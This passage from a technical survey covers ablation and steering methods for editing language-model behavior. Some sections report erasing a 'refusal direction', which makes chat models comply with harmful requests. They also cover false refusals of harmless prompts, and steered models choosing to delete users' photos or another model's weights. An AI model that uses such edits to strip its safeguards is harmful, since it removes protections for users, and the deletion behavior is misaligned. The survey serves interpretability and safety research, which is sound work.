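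Removing heads can also improve an ability. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) tested three models with about 3 billion parameters on arithmetic, programming and two language benchmarks. For each model and task, they chose up to three heads to remove using one set of questions, then measured the result on a separate set. Accuracy rose in all 12 cases. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%, and the others ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points.

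Their explanation is that some heads hold a compromise between tasks. Suppose two tasks share an input u, which is either 1 or −1. The right answer to task A doesn't depend on u, while the right answer to task B includes the term a·u. If a model has to multiply u by the same coefficient t for both tasks, its squared error is t² on task A and (a − t)² on task B. The average error is smallest at t = a/2, where the error on each task is a²/4. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in a simplified attention model, training can place this compromise in a single head. Removing that head sets t to 0, which eliminates the error on task A but quadruples the error on task B, to a².

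Nobody has shown that the heads in SmolLM3 work this way. But the example illustrates how an edit can raise one benchmark score while making the model worse at something else, so a developer shouldn't take a higher score as evidence that the edit was harmless.

### Compensation by other components

When researchers remove one component, later ones often partly restore what was lost. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed one attention layer, with all its heads, by replacing the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

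A token's final score (its logit) is nearly a sum of contributions from every layer, so McGrath and colleagues could compare each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is removed and all later layers can respond. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, whereas it should have been larger if later layers depended on the removed one.

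When an attention layer at middle depth was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the resulting drop in the answer's score. For example, if the layer had been adding 2 points to the score of "baseball", removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6. The restoration happened in two ways, only the first of which resembles a backup. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its own contribution, as layer 20 did when McGrath and colleagues removed layer 18 on one prompt. Also, some late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less once the attention layer was gone.

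Other researchers had suggested that models learn such backups because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The experiment covered only one kind of prompt. It also removed whole attention layers, so the figure for a single head could be quite different.

A behavior can persist after its main source is removed because other components compensate. Compensation also means that if a developer ranks components by how much their removal changes the behavior, those with good backups will rank too low. Removing the backups as well would add to the collateral damage. Directional ablation at every layer avoids part of this problem because it also erases whatever later components write along the same direction.

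A related pattern appears without any removal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to undo part of the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions would be expected to have a cosine near 0.

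This partial reversal was concentrated in certain directions. To find them in Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer by a linear map. Suppose a layer adds an amount δ along some direction, and the next layer responds by adding λδ along the same direction. The net contribution is then

δ + λδ = (1 + λ)δ.

For many of the directions in which a layer wrote most strongly, λ was close to −1, so the net contribution was close to zero. Removing a component that writes along such a direction would change little, because the next layer mostly cancels its output. For another group of directions, λ was around 0.5, so the next layer amplified the contribution.

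Patrawala and colleagues also deleted a layer's contribution from the input to the next layer. The next layer then tended to add a vector in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in the early layers. They caution that such a deletion puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this response may have a different cause from the corrections seen in normal use.

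The two families without the pattern were Phi and GPT-2. Much of the evidence on component removal comes from GPT-2, including the toxicity experiment and the table of sense-selective neurons. Earlier work did find some backup heads in GPT-2. But if neighboring layers in newer models also correct each other, removing components from those models may be less effective than the GPT-2 results suggest.

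### Replacement values and matched controls

The choice between zero and mean ablation can also change which components appear to matter. A head's output a can be written as its average μ plus the variation around that average:

a = μ + (a − μ).

Mean ablation removes only the variation in a component's output, whereas zero ablation also removes the mean, μ. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, mean ablation would hardly affect the model, so the head would seem unimportant. Zero ablation could do serious harm, because later layers were trained with μ always present. In Li and Janson's measurements on GPT-2 Small, zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation, which fits this explanation.

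The toxicity experiment gives another example, since the search selected 12 edges when the replacement value was zero and 84 when it was the average. The two searches also used slightly different values of α, so the replacement value may not account for the whole difference. The head experiments of Gautam, Quirke, Nguyen and their colleagues all used zero ablation, so it is unclear how much of each effect came from losing the head's information and how much from giving later layers an unfamiliar input. Harm from either source matters equally to a developer who intends to deploy the edited model, but the distinction matters for choosing the right components to remove.

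Even a large and repeatable effect may have little to do with the behavior a developer is studying. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested this in GPT-2 Small with a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads separately on 100 examples, selected the five with the largest effects, and measured them again on 100 new examples. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random. None of 1,000 random sets of five matched the selected set. Random heads from the same layers also had much smaller effects, so the layers alone don't explain the result.

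To test whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the effect of removing the same heads on simple addition problems. This left a difference of 0.139 nats, so removing the heads also worsened the model's performance on addition by about 0.27 nats. Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011, and the middle 90% of them ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, which includes the selected heads' result. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets had a difference at least that large.

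Addition is an imperfect control because GPT-2 Small answered none of the problems correctly, so the lower log-probability can't reflect the loss of a working ability. A better explanation is that removing these heads disrupts the model in general. Four of the five are in the first two layers, whose outputs are available to every later layer. The five don't include the two layer 5 heads that Kissane and colleagues found to continue repeated sequences. Each of those two may partly compensate when the other is removed, which would make both look unimportant when Huang removed them one at a time.

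In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads were by contrast clearly more specific to copying than random ones. Head ablation can therefore pass this test, but measuring only the effect on the target task would not have shown that it passed in one model and failed in the other.

Huang also found a programming error that is easy to make. An attention block computes each head's output and then mixes the outputs. The faulty code set a slice of the block's output to zero after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution. It still changed the model's behavior and produced a ranking of "important" heads, but this ranking had almost no correlation with the correct one (0.057), and the top five heads in the two rankings did not overlap.

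### Training a model so that a behavior can be removed

The experiments above use models trained in the ordinary way. Researchers can instead use training to concentrate a behavior in a small, known set of components, so that removing them has a more predictable effect.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to control where a network stores what it learns. Normally, each training example can adjust every parameter. With gradient routing, the developer decides for each kind of data which parts of the network may learn from it. Let h be a layer's output and m a mask with a 1 for each entry that may learn from the current example and a 0 for each entry that may not. The layer passes on

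h′ = m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(h),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and stop( ) leaves a value unchanged but prevents the learning signal from flowing back through it. Since h′ is equal to h, the model's prediction for this example doesn't change. But the learning signal reaches earlier parameters only through the entries marked 1. A developer could reserve 100 neurons in this way for toxic text and delete them when training is complete. Anthropic's later selective gradient masking is a method of the same kind.

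Gradient routing requires the developer to know what will be unwanted, and to label data for it, before or during training. Deleting the reserved neurons can also harm the model's other abilities. If ordinary text also trains these neurons, they may become polysemantic. If it doesn't, a smaller part of the network must learn everything else. The reserved neurons also remain active during training, so the rest of the network may come to depend on their output.

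Circuit condensation, by contrast, starts from a finished model. A circuit is a set of components and edges that is enough to produce a behavior, and in ordinary models it often has hundreds of edges. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, shrinks it by repeating four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated importance for the behavior.
2. Cut the least important 30%.
3. Train a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, until the model's outputs through the remaining edges match those of the original model.
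4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behavior has fallen by no more than 0.05 and perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

A cut edge carries the activation from a matched prompt that has a different correct answer. The procedure uses these cuts only to find the circuit. All the edges are restored in the finished model, and a developer can disable the behavior by cutting the few edges in the circuit.

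Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviors in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges and were on average 8.1 times smaller than those found by the best method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Cutting them drastically affected the target behavior, while cutting the same number of random edges usually had little effect.

| Behavior | Accuracy before | After cutting the circuit | After cutting random edges |
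|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name (the "Mary and John" task) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Completing Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Guessing on the name task would give an accuracy of 0.50, so the behavior was almost entirely gone. All the other edges stayed open, including any that might have served as backups, and they did not restore it. These cuts were much more effective than the 12 made against toxicity in GPT-2.

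However, some of the effect may come from the replacement values. Activations from a prompt with a different right answer can push the model toward that answer, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing could help explain why accuracy on two of the behaviors fell to zero. A deployed model would also have no matched prompt to supply these values, so a developer would have to use others, and the results might be weaker.

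The accuracies in the table are for the target behavior, and the evidence about other behaviors is less direct. Training the model to condense one behavior made that behavior's circuit 2 to 16 times easier to isolate and left the circuits for the other three at their original size. But two circuits can share an edge, so removing one circuit could still damage the other.

The training itself also raised perplexity on a separate set of Wikipedia articles by a median of 9% before anyone removed a behavior. All four behaviors consist of predicting a single token, with matched prompts that differ in the right answer, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a habit that shapes a whole reply, such as asking needless questions.

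## How narrow is removing a single direction?

Erasing one direction can suppress a behavior more fully than removing a few heads or edges has usually done, often with little change on general benchmarks. Refusal is the best-documented case. In 13 chat models, a single direction largely determined whether the model declined a harmful request. Erasing a direction is more likely to impair closely related behaviors than benchmark performance. Researchers estimate the direction from examples, so the estimate includes anything else that distinguishes those examples. Even an accurate direction may contribute to several behaviors.

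### Estimating a direction from examples

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. To find a direction for it, a developer could collect one set of conversations in which the model endorses a false claim and another in which it corrects one. Averaging the activations over each set gives two vectors, μ₊ and μ₋. The estimate is their difference, scaled to length one:

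v = μ₊ − μ₋

u = v / ‖v‖

Jalal-Kamali found the direction for clarifying questions in this way. Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply the same method to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure is automatic once it has a plain-language description of the trait. Subtracting a multiple of the vector suppresses the trait.

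Averaging cancels random variation within each set but keeps consistent differences between the two sets. Sycophantic replies often begin with "Yes" and corrections with "Actually", so v will also contain a part for general agreement. Suppose sycophancy and ordinary agreement have the perpendicular directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the two sets differ by 3 units along a and 4 along b. Then v = (3, 4) and u = (0.6, 0.8). By the cos²θ rule, erasing u removes 36% of the sycophancy feature's squared length and 64% of the ordinary agreement feature's. This would damage the model's ability to agree with true statements more than it would reduce sycophancy.

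A skewed choice of topics can have a similar effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this on ten concepts by drawing about 90% of the examples from one topic. One version of the mean-difference vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction for that topic, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Its score for steering the model toward the intended concept fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the part along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

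Some confounds are harder to avoid because they come from the task itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradictory pairs, a model is right almost exactly when it answers "contradiction" and wrong when it answers "entailment". The difference between its successes and failures therefore largely reflects a preference for one answer word rather than better reasoning. A sycophancy dataset would have the same flaw if every sycophantic answer were "agree" and every honest one "disagree".

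*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical question answering. Researchers estimated separate directions for different kinds of failure, but 88% of each aligned with a shared direction that distinguished incorrect from correct answers. Steering with this shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

Better controls reduce the problem. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models. They compared sentences about pain with five kinds of control: fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral statements. Each kind except the neutral statements shares some property with pain, so the comparison subtracts part of that property. They then found the main directions that together account for half the variance among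 the control sentences, and projected those out of the estimate too.

Even so, the direction still responded partly to injury. In every model, sentences about injuries that explicitly did not hurt scored below sentences about pain but above all the other controls. For sycophancy, suitable controls might include sincere agreement with true claims and polite replies that correct the user.

### Erasing a concept with the least change

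Even with good examples, a developer must decide how to erase what distinguishes them. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) studied how to erase a concept so that no linear classifier, which judges an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, can predict it better than a constant guess. They proved that this holds if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual loss functions, a linear classifier can do no better on the real activations than it would if each were replaced by its class average, which would then be the same for every class.

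For a concept with two classes, such as sycophantic or not, it is therefore enough to neutralize the mean-difference direction, and EleutherAI's *diff in means* notes that it is also necessary. Many edits do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. If μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together, the formula for two classes reduces to

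x′ = x − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v].

Directional ablation also subtracts a multiple of v, but it chooses a different multiple:

x′ = x − v · [vᵀx] / [vᵀv].

The two formulas agree when the average is zero and all coordinates are uncorrelated with variance one, as *MidSteer* (2026) also proves. Otherwise, LEACE gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose v = (1, 1), the average is zero, and the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 9 and 1. The first coordinate might vary mostly with the topic of conversation. Directional ablation subtracts (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) times v, while LEACE subtracts (0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂) times v. An activation of (6, 0) becomes (3, −3) under directional ablation but (5.4, −0.6) under LEACE. Both edits make the class averages equal, but the mean squared change is 5 for directional ablation and 1.8 for LEACE.

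The difference can be large in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that also blocks every linear classifier, but doesn't correct for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Much of the older method's harm was therefore avoidable damage to other information. Someone who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

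LEACE's guarantee is about linear classifiers on a particular collection of examples, and it leaves several ways for a behavior to survive:

- **Nonlinear information.** Two classes can have the same average but different spreads, and the MLP blocks in a language model can make use of such differences. Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing all nonlinear information without other damage is impossible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.
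- **Rankings.** Even with equal averages, a linear score can still rank members of one class above members of the other more often than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.
- **Differences within groups.** The guarantee covers the examples as a whole. Sycophantic and honest replies could have the same average overall but different averages among medical questions, if other topics have the opposite difference.
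- **New situations.** In the example with u = (0.6, 0.8), erasing u makes the averages of the two sets equal. But sycophancy keeps 64% of its squared length, which becomes visible once it occurs without the usual signs of agreement.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the vectors that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies, then predicted each person's profession from the edited vectors. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. Differences within groups probably explain why a gap remained, because the measure compares women and men within each profession, and LEACE doesn't guarantee equal averages there.

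Erasing information about a behavior also differs from removing the behavior. LEACE moves both sets of activations to the overall average, so if half the examples are sycophantic, the edited model might be moderately sycophantic all the time. Erasure can also remove information that the model doesn't use. In BERT, linear classifiers detected parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing that information did the most harm in layer 11. In the medical models, removing three directions reduced a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find them but had almost no effect on new data. Steering along those directions did not reliably change the models' answers.

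### One direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues provided the original evidence that one direction can control a complex behavior. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and estimated a mean-difference direction for refusal in each. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction greatly reduced refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

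In some settings, the direction did not account for all refusals. On another set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 models complied 61% to 80% of the time without a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With their default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, they complied 4% to 23% of the time. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models. Some models can evidently still refuse by other means when instructed to answer safely.

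Arditi and colleagues ran six benchmarks on each of the 13 models before and after the edit. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change (points) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 (Yi 34B) |
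| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 (Llama-3 8B) |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) |

On the first five benchmarks, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost some on MMLU and WinoGrande. This is strong evidence that the edit preserves general abilities. The evidence for most component-level edits is weaker because it comes from fewer models.

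TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. The benchmark's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where a cautious model might challenge the premise or refuse to answer. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, and the unedited Llama-3 8B's answer was that there is no conclusive evidence that they are. Even if a developer considers such changes intended, the edit affected more than requests for harmful help.

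It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. If so, erasing it might weaken the model's ability to recognize danger in tasks such as moderating comments or warning a user about a risky plan, and none of the six benchmarks tests this ability.

### Reducing false refusals

Many developers would rather remove only false refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request that sounds harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a separate direction for these refusals. Erasing that direction from Llama-2 7B stopped the false refusals on the paper's main test, but the model also began to answer nearly half of the harmful requests.

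To protect the true refusals, they subtracted from the false-refusal direction w its projection onto the true-refusal direction r, where r has length one:

w′ = w − λ r(rᵀw).

With λ = 1, the new direction is perpendicular to r, so erasing it doesn't change how far an activation extends along r.

| Direction erased from Llama-2 7B | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but harmful-sounding requests answered |
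|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| False refusal, as first estimated | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal, made perpendicular to true refusal | 3.1% | 65.6% |

This improved specificity but reduced efficacy, since the model still refused about a third of the harmless requests. A developer can choose a point in between by setting λ below 1. This matters for ambiguous requests, such as how to cut the head off a fish, which a developer may or may not want the model to treat with caution.

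The method also worked in four other models, though the gains varied. Llama-2 70B went from answering 4.7% of the harmless requests to 30.5%, while Gemma 7B went from 60.9% to 74.2%. Scores on MMLU and ARC fell by at most 1.1 points. More importantly, some models also answered slightly more harmful requests. Of the 128 tested, Llama-2 7B went from answering 1.6% to 5.4%, or from about two requests to seven, and Llama-3 8B went from 3.1% to 6.1%. The rate fell slightly in two of the other models, so some of the increase may be noise. But two directions at right angles can still affect the same behavior, because later layers can combine them.

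### When zero is not neutral

Directional ablation sets the amount along u to zero, which assumes that zero means the behavior is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that this assumption often fails. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the amount along u when the behavior is absent.

Suppose that activations typically extend 56 units along the direction for sycophancy when a reply is sycophantic and 50 units when it isn't. Removing the behavior should take away about 6 units. Directional ablation takes away all 56 and leaves the activation in a region that the model may never have encountered. Marshall and colleagues instead set the amount along u to its average when the behavior is absent:

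x′ = x − u(uᵀx) + u(uᵀμ₋).

Zero ablation of an attention head can do harm for the same reason.

The correction made a large difference in one model, a version of RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary instead of using attention. The model produced a jumble of digits and word fragments after plain directional ablation, but wrote coherent text with the correction. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

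The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested still scored well on benchmarks after plain ablation, which suggests that zero is often close enough to neutral in transformers. Plain ablation could be harmful in another architecture or for another behavior. LEACE makes a smaller average change to the activations than plain ablation, but in preliminary trials, Marshall and colleagues found that it did not improve control over refusal and was often harmful.

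### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. For instance, a question may lack necessary information or assume that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. By the cos²θ rule, erasing one direction would typically remove 16% to 36% of the squared length of another. Refusals based on safety or policy were more similar to one another than to refusals based on missing information or lack of ability.

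Part of this similarity may come from the method. Ten of the 11 directions used a common pool of harmless requests for comparison, so the same average was subtracted each time. If a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between a − c and b − c is already

(a − c) · (b − c) / (‖a − c‖ ‖b − c‖) = 1/2,

even though a and b have nothing in common. A cosine of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism on its own.

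The interventions provide better evidence. Adding almost any of the 11 directions at high strength made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made the models stress that they are not human, while the one for incomplete requests made them briefly express confusion. An analysis with sparse autoencoders also found a core of features common to all the kinds of refusal, and others specific to one or a few kinds.

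Erasing a direction for one kind of refusal usually removed only a small share of refusals on a test set that mixed all the kinds. The share ranged from 0% to 14% in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama 3 8B and 1% to 74% in Qwen 7B. Erasing a direction estimated from all 11 kinds together removed 81%, 70% and 87% respectively.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' report that erasing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse while leaving many others in place. In the mixed test, the same direction removed at most 14% of refusals in any model. Either way, the combined direction's success supports the view that different kinds of refusal share a large component. It also limits the single-direction claim of Arditi and colleagues, who studied only harmful requests. One direction can suppress most refusals, but a direction estimated from one kind of refusal may leave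 the other kinds largely intact.

### Effects on neighboring behaviors

If two behaviors share a direction, erasing one behavior should affect the other. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2026) tested how well this overlap predicts side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The behaviors it studied are mostly narrow, such as refusing requests about copyright or being sycophantic about history. It represented each one by a plane (a two-dimensional subspace) instead of a single direction.

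Two planes can meet at two different angles, called principal angles. The overlap is the average of their squared cosines. If the columns of B and B′ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces and k is their dimension, this equals

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ cos²θᵢ = (1/k) ‖BᵀB′‖²,

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of all entries in the matrix. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. For single directions, the formula gives cos²θ. For larger subspaces, it is the average share of squared length that features spread evenly over one subspace lose when a developer erases the other.

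All categories of refusal involve the same choice between refusing and complying, which would make any two of them look similar. Sharma and colleagues therefore identified a "decision subspace", made up of the two directions most correlated with that choice, and removed it before measuring the overlap between categories. They also measured the angle between each category's subspace and the decision subspace. A small angle means strong "decision coupling", so erasing the category's subspace should have a large effect on the model's choices in general.

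To measure the effects, they asked the model to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY and calculated the margin

M = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY).

Erasing a category's plane changed the margin almost as much for other categories as for its own. In Llama-3-8B, the average size of the change was 4.06 nats for the target category and 3.71 for the others. The figures were 5.03 and 4.73 in Gemma-2-9B, and 3.11 and 2.99 in Mistral-7B. Erasing random planes changed the margin by only 0.013 to 0.025 nats, so the side effects were not a general result of removing two dimensions.

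The results for Gemma-2-9B at one layer show how poorly the edits followed the categories.

| Category erased | Smallest angle to the decision subspace | Change in margin for that category | Change for the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | 49° | −8.17 | −6.71 to −8.73 |
| Deceptive or malicious | 75° | −7.86 | −6.99 to −7.86 |
| Harmful | 57° | −0.47 | −0.21 to −0.34 |
| Sexual content | 80° | +0.98 | +0.31 to +1.31 |
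| Copyright | 37° | +3.84 | +2.85 to +3.44 |

Within each row, the changes are nearly the same for every category. Each edit seems to have shifted the model's overall tendency to refuse rather than its response to one kind of request. Erasing the copyright plane made the model more inclined to refuse, even in copyright cases.

The effects were also asymmetric, although the overlap between two planes is the same whichever one is erased. Erasing the "against policy" plane lowered the margin for harmful requests by 6.71 nats, which reduces the odds of refusing by a factor of about 800. Erasing the "harmful" plane lowered the margin for "against policy" requests by only 0.21 nats, a factor of about 1.2. Across all pairs of categories, the correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B, so overlap explained between 3% and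 18% of the variation. Ong and colleagues also found that the similarity between two directions poorly predicted side effects.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that decision coupling explains much of the rest, with strong effects mainly where both overlap and coupling are high. The evidence for this is mixed. In the table, the "deceptive" plane is one of the furthest from the decision subspace, yet erasing it had some of the largest effects. In an appendix on larger models, they report that effects were stronger at larger angles, which mean weaker coupling, in several models. A developer can't yet rely on either measure instead of testing the behaviors directly.

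The pattern for sycophancy was similar. In Gemma-2-9B, erasing the plane for sycophancy on opinion questions lowered the model's tendency to agree by 8.28 nats on those questions and by 7.13 to 7.82 nats on questions about geography, history, mathematics and science. Erasing the plane for sycophancy on science questions raised that tendency by 0.40 nats on science questions and by 1.72 nats on opinion questions. The overlap between the two planes was 0.44.

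A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy on every subject may welcome this spillover. The experiments also make spillover more likely than usual, because all the categories within each behavior share the same pair of possible answers. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether erasing refusal changes sycophancy, or whether shifts in the margin carry over to full replies. Their results show that one kind of refusal is hard to remove alone, but they don't show that removing refusal as a whole damages unrelated behaviors.

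They also compared subspaces of different sizes in Gemma-2-9B.

| Dimensions erased | Average effect on the target (nats) | Average effect on other categories (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Removing a single direction was the most selective edit but had only half the effect of removing a plane. Removing a third dimension added damage without making the edit more effective. Sharma and colleagues also tried removing only part of the activation's projection onto the plane, but this did not help much because the effects on the target and on other categories shrank together.

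Side effects can also appear in behaviors with no obvious connection to the target. Tagliabue and colleagues added their pain direction to Qwen 2.5 models and had them choose between buttons, some of which deleted a user's photos or another model's weights. Steered and fine-tuned models pressed harmful buttons in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% for unsteered models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on factual questions was 69% with steering and 68.5% without. Adding a direction can push activations well outside their normal range, so erasing the same direction might have much milder effects. In either case, a test of factual knowledge would not have detected the change in behavior.

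## Do subspaces found by distributed alignment search carry the behavior?

A mean-difference direction shows where two sets of examples differ, but not whether the model uses that difference. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead adjusts a subspace until copying its contents from one input to another changes the model's answer in a predicted way. This is more direct evidence that a subspace can control a behavior, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that subspace or that erasing it would remove the behavior.

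### Learning a subspace by swapping

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A researcher starts with a guess about a variable that the model computes on the way to its answer. Take the sentence "After Mary and John reached the park, John threw a ball to", which should continue with "Mary". The variable could be whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The search then has five steps:

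1. Pair this base input with a source input, such as the same sentence with "John and Mary" in the opening clause.
2. Work out the counterfactual answer, which is what the base input would produce if only the variable took its value from the source. Here the model should treat the first name, Mary, as the repeated one and answer "John".
3. Run the model on both inputs, take the activations at a chosen layer and token, and multiply each by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the space without stretching it.
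4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotate back, and let the model finish.
5. Adjust R so that the counterfactual answer becomes more likely, and repeat with other pairs. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

Let x be the base activation, x̃ the source activation, and D a matrix with ones in the first k places of its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Steps 3 and 4 then give

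x′ = Rᵀ[(I − D)Rx + DRx̃] = x − UUᵀx + UUᵀx̃,

where the columns of U are the first k rows of R. This is an interchange intervention confined to a subspace, and DAS is a way to learn U. If y* is the counterfactual answer, training minimizes

−Σ log P(y* | base input, with x replaced by x′)

over many pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model's answer after the swap is y*.

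Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a network that has two neurons and computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. Taking only p from the source should make the output true. But copying neuron h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still false, and copying h₂ gives even less. Rotating the two neurons by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates, so p lies along a direction that combines both neurons rather than in either one. Copying the p coordinate gives a sum of 1.88, which makes the output true.

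They found a similar contrast in a small trained network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesized that the network first decides whether each pair matches. In the first layer, DAS reached up to 100% accuracy on its training pairs, while the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%, where guessing would give 50%. In the third layer, even DAS did little better than guessing.

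A subspace with a perfect score may still not contain what it seems to. Geiger and colleagues found a 256-dimensional subspace in BERT that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". With a second search inside that subspace, they could split it almost perfectly into parts that encode the identities of the two words. Erasing the subspace to stop BERT from judging entailment would therefore also delete information about which words were in the input.

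The original method requires a manual search over the number of dimensions, k. Boundless DAS, the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), instead learns a mask that sets how many rotated coordinates to swap.

### Changing a city's continent but not its language

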